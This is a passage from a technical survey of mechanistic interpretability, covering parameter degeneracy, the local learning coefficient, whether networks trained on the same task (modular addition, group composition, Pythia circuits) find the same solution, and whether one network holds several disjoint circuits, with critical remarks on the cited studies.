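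An attention head has far more freedom. In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix W_V compresses each 768-number vector in the residual stream to 64 numbers, and its output matrix W_O expands the result back to 768. In between, the head only takes weighted sums over positions. As Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, only the product W_O W_V affects the output. Take any 64 × 64 matrix M that has an inverse, and replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹. The product becomes

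W_O M⁻¹ M W_V = W_O W_V

and the head does exactly what it did before. M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and a small change to any of them leaves it invertible. The two matrices, which hold 98,304 numbers between them, can therefore change together in 4,096 independent directions without any effect.

The query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, can also change without affecting the head's behavior, as long as their product stays the same. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), the query-key product and the value-output product together fully determine that behavior. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the two pairs of matrices have about 1.2 million free directions, or roughly 1% of the model's 124 million parameters. Many newer models have somewhat less of this freedom because they encode positions by rotating the query and key vectors,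 a method called RoPE, and only some of the changes that preserve the query-key product are compatible with the rotations.

Symmetries make it hard to compare networks by their weights, and they can make averaging two networks fail, just as averaging conductances failed for the model neurons. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) took separately trained models with the same architecture and moved in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's, recording the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Between two Pythia models with a billion parameters each, the loss peaked at 4.60 above the average of the endpoints. The blended model at that peak typically gave the correct token about a hundredth of the probability that the originals did. Li and Shen then searched for the symmetry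 transformations that most reduced the height of this peak, called the barrier, including a rotation of the entire residual stream. The barrier fell to 0.23, at which the blended model typically gave the correct token about four fifths of the original probability.

Much of the apparent distance between the two models therefore came from arbitrary coordinates. This doesn't show that they compute in the same way, because Li and Shen chose the transformations to minimize the barrier itself. After the transformations, the barrier was still considerably higher for OLMo models with 7 billion parameters than for Pythia models of similar size.

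### Freedom that depends on the data

Mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under certain conditions, two settings of a tanh network compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden units and flipping the signs of their weights. In ReLU networks, settings can be equivalent in other ways. For example, ReLU(ax + b) is zero for every x when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other.

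For any given input, all these settings produce the same output. Training only compares a network's outputs with the right answers on the training data, so it also cannot distinguish settings that match on that data but differ elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three features of a network that allow its parameters to change without changing its outputs on the training data.

One reason is a linear dependence among activations, the values that a layer's units output. Suppose that on all the training data, unit C's activation equals unit A's plus unit B's. Raising the weight from C to a unit in the next layer by 1, and lowering the weights from A and B to that unit by 1, leaves that unit's input unchanged on this data. The same change is possible for every unit in the next layer, so if that layer has 100 units, a single dependence gives 100 independent directions in which the weights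 can move without affecting the network's output on the training data.

Dependence among gradients, like dependence among activations, can allow parameters to change without changing the function. These gradients measure how the network's output responds to small changes in each unit's input. Suppose two units are always active and the later layers use only their sum. Strengthening a connection into one unit and weakening the matching connection into the other by the same amount then has no effect on the output. Dependent gradients are a less reliable sign of this freedom than dependent activations, because gradients describe only small changes. In some networks, a larger change of the same kind does alter the output.

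Weights can also change without affecting the network's outputs on the training data when two ReLU units are active on exactly the same training inputs. Both units pass on their totals on those inputs and output zero on all others, so the pair behaves like part of a network without ReLUs. Adding half of unit B's incoming weights to unit A's makes A output its old value plus half of B's. Subtracting half of A's outgoing weights from B's cancels this addition. The pair has two such free directions, one for mixing B into A and one for mixing A into B. Similarly, if two 64-dimensional attention heads in the same layer attend to the same positions throughout the training data, they can gain 8,192 free directions beyond those that every head has.

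Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The dependences may also fail to hold on unfamiliar inputs. Two settings that produce the same outputs throughout training can then produce different ones, much as crab ganglia with the same rhythm broke down in different ways when researchers heated them. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces this risk because it pushes weights that don't affect the network's outputs on the training data toward zero.

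Parameters can vary more when the network's outputs only have to stay the same on a narrower set of inputs, and some researchers use this to look for mechanisms. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that knows the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact should be free to change on inputs that don't involve it. They therefore treat a mechanism as a direction in parameter space that matters for only some inputs. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use a different method to find such directions. In a toy network that squeezes five features through two hidden units, they recovered a separate part for each feature. The evidence from full-sized models is still preliminary.

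### The local learning coefficient

Counting free directions one at a time misses those that are only nearly free. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a single number for the whole neighborhood of a trained setting. Allow the loss to rise by at most a small amount ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that stay within this limit. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

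V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, formally the limit of ε · d(log V)/dε as ε goes to zero. When λ is lower, more of the nearby settings remain acceptable as ε shrinks, so the solution is more degenerate.

For one parameter with loss w², the acceptable settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2√ε and the exponent λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and gives V = 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If a model has d parameters and each one independently raises the loss quadratically, λ = d/2. This is why 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters.

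*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates the effect of a shared constraint with the loss K = (u + v)². Only the sum matters, so if u rises by 3 and v falls by 3, the loss stays the same. The settings with K below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip has a fixed length and a width proportional to √ε, so its area is also proportional to √ε, and the two parameters have a joint coefficient of 1/2. Holding either parameter fixed gives the other a coefficient of 1/2 by itself. Adding these separate values gives 1, which counts the single constraint twice. The network that computes 6x is a similar case, since its two weights only have to multiply to 6.

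In practice, researchers can't let ε go to zero, because a trained network's weights always contain some noise. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure the coefficient at a chosen tolerance. They show how much the choice matters with the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

where c is much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. Well below that loss, the quadratic term dominates, V is close to 2√ε/c and the coefficient is close to 1/2. Well above it, the quartic term dominates, V is close to 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is close to 1/4. Solving L(w) = ε for w gives the exact value at any tolerance:

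λ(ε) = ¼ · [1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)]

The formula depends only on the ratio of ε to c⁴, so the crossover lies near a loss of c⁴. At 2c⁴ the coefficient is exactly 1/3. Bushnaq and colleagues mistakenly place the crossover at c^(1/4), which for c = 0.1 is a loss of about 0.56. The change happens around 0.0001, and at a loss of 0.01 the coefficient has already fallen to 0.26. They are still right that the same parameter counts as a whole parameter at a fine tolerance and as half of one at a coarse tolerance.

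They also replace the training loss with a comparison between the altered network's outputs and the original's, because two different functions can have the same average loss. How to choose the tolerance is still an open problem. One option they suggest is the typical variation between networks trained from different random starting points.

Singular learning theory also predicts that learning favors solutions with low coefficients, which would explain why degenerate solutions are common. The theory strictly applies to an idealized learner that weighs every setting by how well it fits a very large amount of data. Language models instead learn by gradient descent, which follows one path through the settings, so the prediction is plausible but unproven for them.

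### A test in Pythia-1B

It seems reasonable to expect a task to constrain a component's parameters more tightly if the component contributes more to that task. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 public checkpoints, or snapshots from its training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 components. The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket has to be ")".

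The researchers first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components. Early components encode the brackets and track which are open, later heads read off the type of bracket that must come next, and MLP blocks near the end turn this into a prediction. When the researchers removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left accuracy at about 60%.

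They then measured how steeply the model's predictions change when a component's weights move in a random direction, a quantity based on the Fisher information. They compared this steepness with the component's causal effect, or how far the predictions shift when its output is set to zero. Changes in steepness and causal effect between neighboring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components.

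Nearly all of that figure could come from a trend shared by the whole model. Each component's steepness had a correlation of 0.50 with the median causal effect of all the components, and 0.26 with the causal effect of a random other component. For 82% of components, steepness matched their own causal effect more closely than it typically matched another component's. Steepness therefore carries some information about individual components, but it mostly tracks when the whole model is changing.

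A few very steep directions can produce a high total steepness, whereas the learning coefficient reflects how many directions the task constrains. Ji and colleagues' estimate of this coefficient was more specific to each component. Changes in the estimate had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. The correlation with causal effect was 0.09 inside the circuit and 0.47 among the other 118 components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by growing stronger along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't raise the coefficient. A measure of how predictions respond to a slight rescaling of a component's output matched causal effect most closely, with a correlation of 0.97. This is less surprising, since causal effect is measured by setting the output to zero, which is an extreme rescaling.

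The study also compared two measures of interaction between pairs of components. The first is how far the response to rescaling both outputs departs from anything the two separate responses could produce. The second is the part of the joint ablation effect that goes beyond the sum of the separate effects. Across 43 pairs from the circuit, the correlation between the two measures was 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh sets of inputs, compared with about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The geometry therefore contains a little information about interactions.

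The eight heads in the first layer partly share a role, like u and v in the earlier example. Their joint coefficient was 5.8% lower than the sum of their separate coefficients. Changes in their summed steepness correlated with changes in the sum of their separate causal effects (0.71), but had almost no correlation with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Measuring components one at a time can therefore miss what they do as a group.

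These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their estimated learning coefficients gave a similar order to ranking them by ablation on the bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Many settings, one mechanism

A low learning coefficient shows that many nearby settings make nearly the same predictions, but they may all use the same mechanism. The 4,096 free directions in an attention head's value and output matrices are the clearest example. Moving the weights along them produces infinitely many settings, but in every one the head attends to the same positions and adds the same vector to the residual stream. Ablating the head or patching its output therefore has the same effect in each setting, and a circuit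 search would find the same edges with the same scores.

The 6x network shows why patching is insensitive to such changes. With weights of 2 and 3, an input of 5 produces a middle value of 10, and with weights of 1 and 6 it produces 5. If a researcher copies each network's middle value into that network's run on another input, both networks output 30. If the researcher instead sets the middle value to 1 by hand, the outputs are 3 and 6, because the two networks store the same quantity in different units, like a length in meters and in feet. Copying values from the network's own runs avoids the problem because those values are already in the right units.

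Other pairs of settings differ in more than units. Ji and colleagues note that two implementations can have identical outputs and still respond differently to interventions on their internal values. Two devices that each contained a different path from the logic-gate example would be such a pair, because their intermediate steps differ. To show that two settings use different mechanisms, a researcher needs to find differences of this kind, not just different weights.

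It isn't always clear which differences between parameter settings should count as differences in mechanism. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions such as ReLUs. For one network that learned where various items belong in a hierarchy, they found settings that preserved every output while rearranging the hidden layer's activity almost arbitrarily. In one of these settings, the items' positions in the hidden layer trace the outline of an elephant, so the similarities between items in that layer reflect the elephant and not the hierarchy. The network still multiplies its input by the same overall matrix, so it seems natural to describe this as the same computation with a different internal code. But someone who identified mechanisms by comparing hidden activity, as many neuroscientists do,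 would conclude that the elephant network works differently.

### Constraints that break symmetries

A preference among settings that compute the same function can remove much of this freedom. In the 6x network, suppose we prefer the smallest sum of squared weights. Weights of 1 and 6 give 37, weights of 2 and 3 give 13, and two weights of √6 (about 2.45) give 12, the minimum. Only that last setting and the one with both signs flipped reach it. Braun, Grant and Saxe prove a general version for their networks. Minimizing the sum of squared weights fixes the hidden activity up to rotations and reflections, so the similarities between items are the same in every network that reaches the minimum. Requiring the output to withstand noise in the weights also forces the hidden activity to reflect the task, but requiring it to withstand noise in the inputs does not, nor does requiring good generalization.

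The remaining freedom to rotate matters to anyone who studies individual neurons, because rotation mixes what different neurons encode. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that simple biological limits remove this freedom in the brain, because firing rates can't be negative and every spike uses energy. Take two neurons that encode two independent quantities, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and measure energy use by the average of their summed squared firing rates. If each neuron encodes one quantity, this average is 2/3. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one neuron encode the sum of the quantities and the other their difference. The difference is often negative, so the second neuron needs a constant background rate to keep its firing rate from going below zero. This raises the average by 75%, to 7/6. The code that uses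 less energy is therefore the one in which each neuron encodes a single quantity.

This result depends on the quantities being sufficiently independent. Reordering is a separate matter, because swapping two identical neurons has no effect unless something else distinguishes them, as their positions do in a brain. Long connections take up space and use energy, so neurons that work together tend to sit close together.

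Whittington and Dorrell suspect that most other biological details, such as ion channels, support whatever algorithm the brain uses but don't determine it. They concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

Constraints can also determine which mechanism a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a small ReLU network that sorts four points into two classes. The x and y coordinates determine the class only in combination, while a third coordinate, z, separates the classes directly by a gap. The network learns to read z with two hidden units when the gap is wide, but ignores z and uses a separate unit for each point when the gap is narrow. Both solutions classify all four points correctly. The researchers who devised the task attributed the switch between them to which solution the network learns faster, while Whittington and Dorrell show that penalizing energy use also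 produces it.

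## Do networks trained on the same task find the same solution?

Changing the data can lead a network to a different mechanism, as it did in the network that sorts four points. The effect of changing only the architecture or the random starting weights is less obvious. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features (the properties of the input that a network represents) and similar circuits. As evidence, they pointed to curve detectors, which appear in the early layers of many image networks and are built from similar connections.

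If the universality hypothesis is right, researchers can work out a mechanism in a small model and expect to find it again in a large one. Otherwise, they may have to analyze every model separately. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means the same features and circuits appear in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means only that the models share underlying principles, which each one implements in a somewhat arbitrary way.

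### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have tested universality most thoroughly on modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock (10 + 3 = 1). In these studies, the sums usually wrap around at a larger number, often 59. The networks receive two numbers, a and b, and output a logit for every possible answer c. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that method the clock and described a second one, the pizza.

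With 12 numbers, the clock adds 10 and 3 like this:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°. The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it needs the formula cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B and a similar one for the sine. Both multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which attention makes possible.
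3. Score each answer c by cos(30° · (a + b − c)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The pizza begins with the same circle but avoids the multiplication:

1. Place the numbers as before. The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1).
2. Take the midpoint, (0.25, 0.07). It lies inside the circle, in the direction 15°. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on this line through the center. Every other answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices.
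3. Double the direction. Both 15° and 195° become 30°, the position of 1. If the midpoint is (x, y), the network can approximate the doubled direction with |x| − |y| as one coordinate and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 as the other. ReLU units compute absolute values easily. For 10 and 3 the result points to 27°, which is still closest to 1.

The pizza's score is approximately |cos(15° · (a − b))| · cos(30° · (a + b − c)). This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. The distance is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, so a single pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

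Networks get around this problem by using several circles. When the modulus is 59, a circle with frequency k places the number n at k · n/59 of a full turn, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network's number vectors, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles the accuracy was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

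To find out what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could respond to the input. At an attention rate of 1, attention works normally. At 0, every position always gets the same weight, and rates in between blend the two. They also varied the network's width from 32 to 512 and its depth from one layer to four. In one-layer networks 128 units wide, low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks switched to the clock only at higher rates. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since attention still assigns a single number to each pair of positions. Networks near the boundary may use both methods, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

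Most of the trained networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular number vectors. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence, but that description is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

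### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing one operation from the set. Turning a 12-hour dial by 10 hours and then by 3 has the same effect as turning it by 1. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two operations from a group and proposed a single algorithm for all such tasks.

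The algorithm relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is highest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a dial, the matrices are rotations and the sum is twice the clock's score.

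A group usually has several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. For the five cards, the sign representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, while the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used these two. They accounted for 85% of the variation in its 120 logits, and discarding the remaining variation did not make its predictions worse.

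Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starting points for each, and found signs of the same algorithm throughout. The networks were much less consistent in which representations they learned. In 50 runs on the five cards, the sign and standard representations were the most common, but some networks learned others, and the number they learned also varied. The researchers consider this good evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

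Random starting weights probably explain part of the variation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyzes an idealized form of training in which these weights favor no representation, and proves that a given neuron is equally likely to learn any representation except the trivial one. The 50 runs were far from evenly split among representations, and no network learned the six-dimensional one, so ordinary training must also favor some representations over others.

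Even the evidence for weak universality is open to dispute. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same card-shuffling tasks and found circuits based on cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that put a given card on top. They concluded that the networks were sorting rearrangements into these sets rather than multiplying matrices.

### One algorithm or two?

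McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one method. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

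This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime. But a neuron that follows a wave around one of the circles is active only for numbers in one part of that circle, so it narrows down the answer. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Neurons on another circle pick out a different set, and after a few circles only one answer fits well. The number of circles needed grows slowly with the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough for addition modulo 59 to give a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by at least a tenth of its own value. For a modulus of one million, 13 are enough.

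They trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. In every architecture, nearly all first-layer neurons were well described by a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. When exact cosets were available, as with a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use the corresponding frequencies. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

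These are real regularities, but part of the unification comes from how approximate cosets are defined. McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron whose activity follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Once we know that the neurons follow waves, we learn nothing more by finding approximate cosets in them. Zhong and colleagues found networks that lack circular number vectors. Those networks would be a better test because their neurons might not follow waves.

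*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, later made the stronger claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The team downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons in each by frequency, and plotted the inputs to each group together. A clock should produce a ring, since it puts every sum on the edge of the circle. Both networks instead produced a filled disc, the shape made by a pizza's midpoints. The team trained hundreds more networks before reaching its conclusion.

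That conclusion goes too far. The team's theorem rules out the clock only because it assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products of the two, and the clock depends on those products. Most neurons fit this assumption, but according to the appendix, a few in the attention networks also carry a wave in a + b, which a clock needs. The networks with and without normal attention also differed considerably, on average, on one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to separate clocks from pizzas, though neither measure classified every network correctly. The data fit better with the view that attention networks work mostly like pizzas but have some clock-like neurons.

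The dispute hasn't changed how most researchers talk about these networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the mechanism for modular addition as the clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both the discovery of two algorithms and the attempt to unify them, and extends the clock to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Earlier researchers had found no clear pattern of frequencies in networks trained to multiply, but they had ordered the numbers by size rather than by exponent.

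### What counts as the same solution

Much of this disagreement is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Clocks and pizzas solve the same problem and both combine evidence from several circles, but their formulas differ because only the pizza's includes the factor that depends on a − b. Even two clocks can differ at the level of individual frequencies.

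Any two successful networks look the same if the description is broad enough. Whether such a description is useful depends on what we want to predict. From the shared method that McCracken and colleagues describe, we can predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but not which sums it will get wrong if we remove all but one circle. We can predict those errors from the networks' formulas, which show that the two networks, like the crab ganglia, are equivalent only until something disturbs them. With one circle left, the pizza network fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other, while the clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the distance between the numbers.

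### Measuring the differences

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks to study how much solutions to the same task differ and what makes them differ more or less. A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and combines each new input with its previous state. Neuroscientists often use such networks as models of brain circuits.

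The networks learned four tasks:

- In the flip-flop task, they had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of several channels.
- In delayed discrimination, they compared the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay.
- In sine wave generation, they received a frequency and had to produce the matching wave.
- In path integration, they tracked a position from speed and direction.

Huang and colleagues usually compared 50 networks that started with different random weights but reached about the same training error. To measure differences in behavior, they doubled the trial length, or the delay in the discrimination task, and calculated how much the networks' errors varied. To compare dynamics, meaning how the internal state changes over time, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicted its next state from earlier ones. They then measured the distance between two networks'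 rules after the rotation or reflection that best aligned them. To compare weights, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between their weights.

| Change in training | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
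| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favoring sparse or low-rank weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The networks' dynamics became more alike, but their weights became less alike. The first result supports the principle that harder problems leave fewer ways to solve them, which the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had proposed on theoretical grounds. Huang and colleagues attribute the second partly to feature learning, in which a network reshapes its internal features rather than just relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more reshaping, so the weights move further from their different starting points. When the researchers strengthened feature learning directly, the dynamics again became more alike and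 the weights less alike.

The results for weights are less secure than those for dynamics. The distance measure corrects for reordered units but not for flipped signs. Because these are tanh networks, two that differ only in such flips compute the same function, yet they would count as different, and the apparent difference would grow with the size of their weights. The comparison across network sizes has another problem. Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights, but for unrelated random matrices whose entries have a fixed typical size, the distance grows only with the square root of that number. The measure would therefore fall as networks grew, even if larger networks were no more alike.

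Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar during training, but it made their behavior more varied on trials longer than those used in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks adapted too closely to the training trials.

In a later summary of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers who want to find shared mechanisms to use larger networks, harder tasks or weight penalties, and those who want to model differences between individual animals to do the reverse. The advice is sensible, but the study measured only average distances and didn't examine tasks known to have several distinct kinds of solution. A smaller distance could therefore mean that one kind had disappeared or that all the networks had moved a little closer together.

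### Language models

Language models are too large to describe as a whole with a formula, so researchers compare smaller parts of them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Their four tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a date with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

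The types of attention head these tasks rely on appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Name mover heads, which copy the correct name in IOI, emerged after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the model kept performing the task, apparently with the same algorithm. Larger models had larger circuits but used similar types of heads.

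This supports weak universality, with some reservations. The Pythia models share a basic design and training data, so they are more alike than models from different developers. Tigges and colleagues also scored heads for roles that earlier researchers had described, which can confirm a known algorithm but could easily miss a new one. They did find one difference from GPT-2 small. Heads that suppress repeated words suppress the correct name in GPT-2's circuit, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong name.

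In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compares models without matching their heads. The method looks for a small set of directions along which a model's internal activity varies a lot and strongly affects the output. Schiffman calls this set a core if the model can do the task with only those directions and fails without them.

In a first test, three small transformers learned to predict a sequence that moves randomly among four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their three-dimensional cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but after a change of coordinates the cores matched almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.99. The networks had clearly learned the same representation in different coordinates. A close match was almost inevitable, though, because the next step depends only on the current state. Any network that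 predicts it well has to represent four sets of probabilities, which takes at most three dimensions.

Three transformers trained on addition modulo 53 agreed less closely. All of them learned rotations, but they used different frequencies and different numbers of them. The number also depended on how long training lasted, so two networks can differ simply because one trained for longer. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the networks came close to using all 26 available frequencies. Schiffman attributes this growth to weight decay penalizing squared weights. Replacing one frequency of strength 1 with four equally useful frequencies of strength ¼ each reduces the total penalty from 1 to 4 × (¼)², or ¼.

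Schiffman then studied six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, plus Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, a single direction in a late layer was enough for matching verbs to subjects. Reversing it made the models produce the wrong verb. After the reversal, one model's probability for "is" following "The key next to the cabinets" fell from 51% to 1%, while its probability for "are" rose from 6% to 75%. The positions of sentences along each model's direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 when the comparison included other families.

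Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since any direction that controls the choice between "is" and "are" must separate singular sentences from plural ones. Schiffman therefore removed the effects of whether the subject and any distracting noun, such as "cabinets", were singular or plural. The correlations remained positive, so sentences that were clearer cases for one model also tended to be clearer cases for another.

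IOI is a more demanding comparison because it takes several steps. In all six models, Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions. Keeping only these dimensions at the two positions preserved the behavior almost completely, while removing them brought performance close to chance. Reversing either core alone switched the answer to the other name.

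Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts the second core from the first. When the first core's contents changed, each model's own map accounted for an average of 77% of the resulting change in the second core. A map from a different model accounted for 60% after the two models' activity was aligned, and about zero when the alignment was scrambled.

This is stronger evidence of a shared solution than the agreement on verbs, because it concerns how one stage of the computation leads to the next and holds across models from different companies. But the map describes only the overall effect of everything between the two positions. Two models could have nearly the same map while different attention heads carry the information, and several sets of heads within a single model might be able to carry it.

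## Can one network contain several circuits for the same task?

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits for the same task that share as few edges as possible, and found pairs that barely overlap. Makou and colleagues also found many different circuits for one task, in the Pythia models, but concluded that these circuits all carry out the same computation. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, but differ on what a circuit search reveals about the model.

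### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues mostly looked for sheaves, which have to do the task with every other edge set to zero. Their search gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e, and a function σ converts it into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping that edge. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the l_e values, with three goals: the edges it keeps should do the task, there should be few of them, and the rest of the model should fail without them. After finding one sheaf, the researchers search again with an added penalty:

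L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the first sheaf

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. The second search penalizes each edge of the first sheaf, so it keeps such an edge only if it helps enough with the other goals.

For the IOI task, this produced one sheaf of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. The two sheaves share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, mostly about grammar, the overlap between pairs of sheaves ranged from 5% to 11%, and accuracy was always above 91%.

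Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, but the two sheaves share twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes would, even though the search penalized every shared edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the random sets would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, and would very rarely share more than about 65. Without the penalty, the sheaves found from two different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, about eleven times as many shared edges as expected by chance, so some edges are clearly more useful for the task than others.

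The sheaves also share many components. Each contains about 70% of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and their components overlap by 64%, compared with roughly 54% for random selections of that size. The sheaves differ mainly in how the components connect.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalized search 20 times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the task has no common core. However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so 11 is far more than expected by chance. The network also got more than 90% of the prompts right with everything except those 11 edges set to zero.

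### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found three edges that score 86.7% alone. The edges form a chain:

1. The input feeds the first MLP block.
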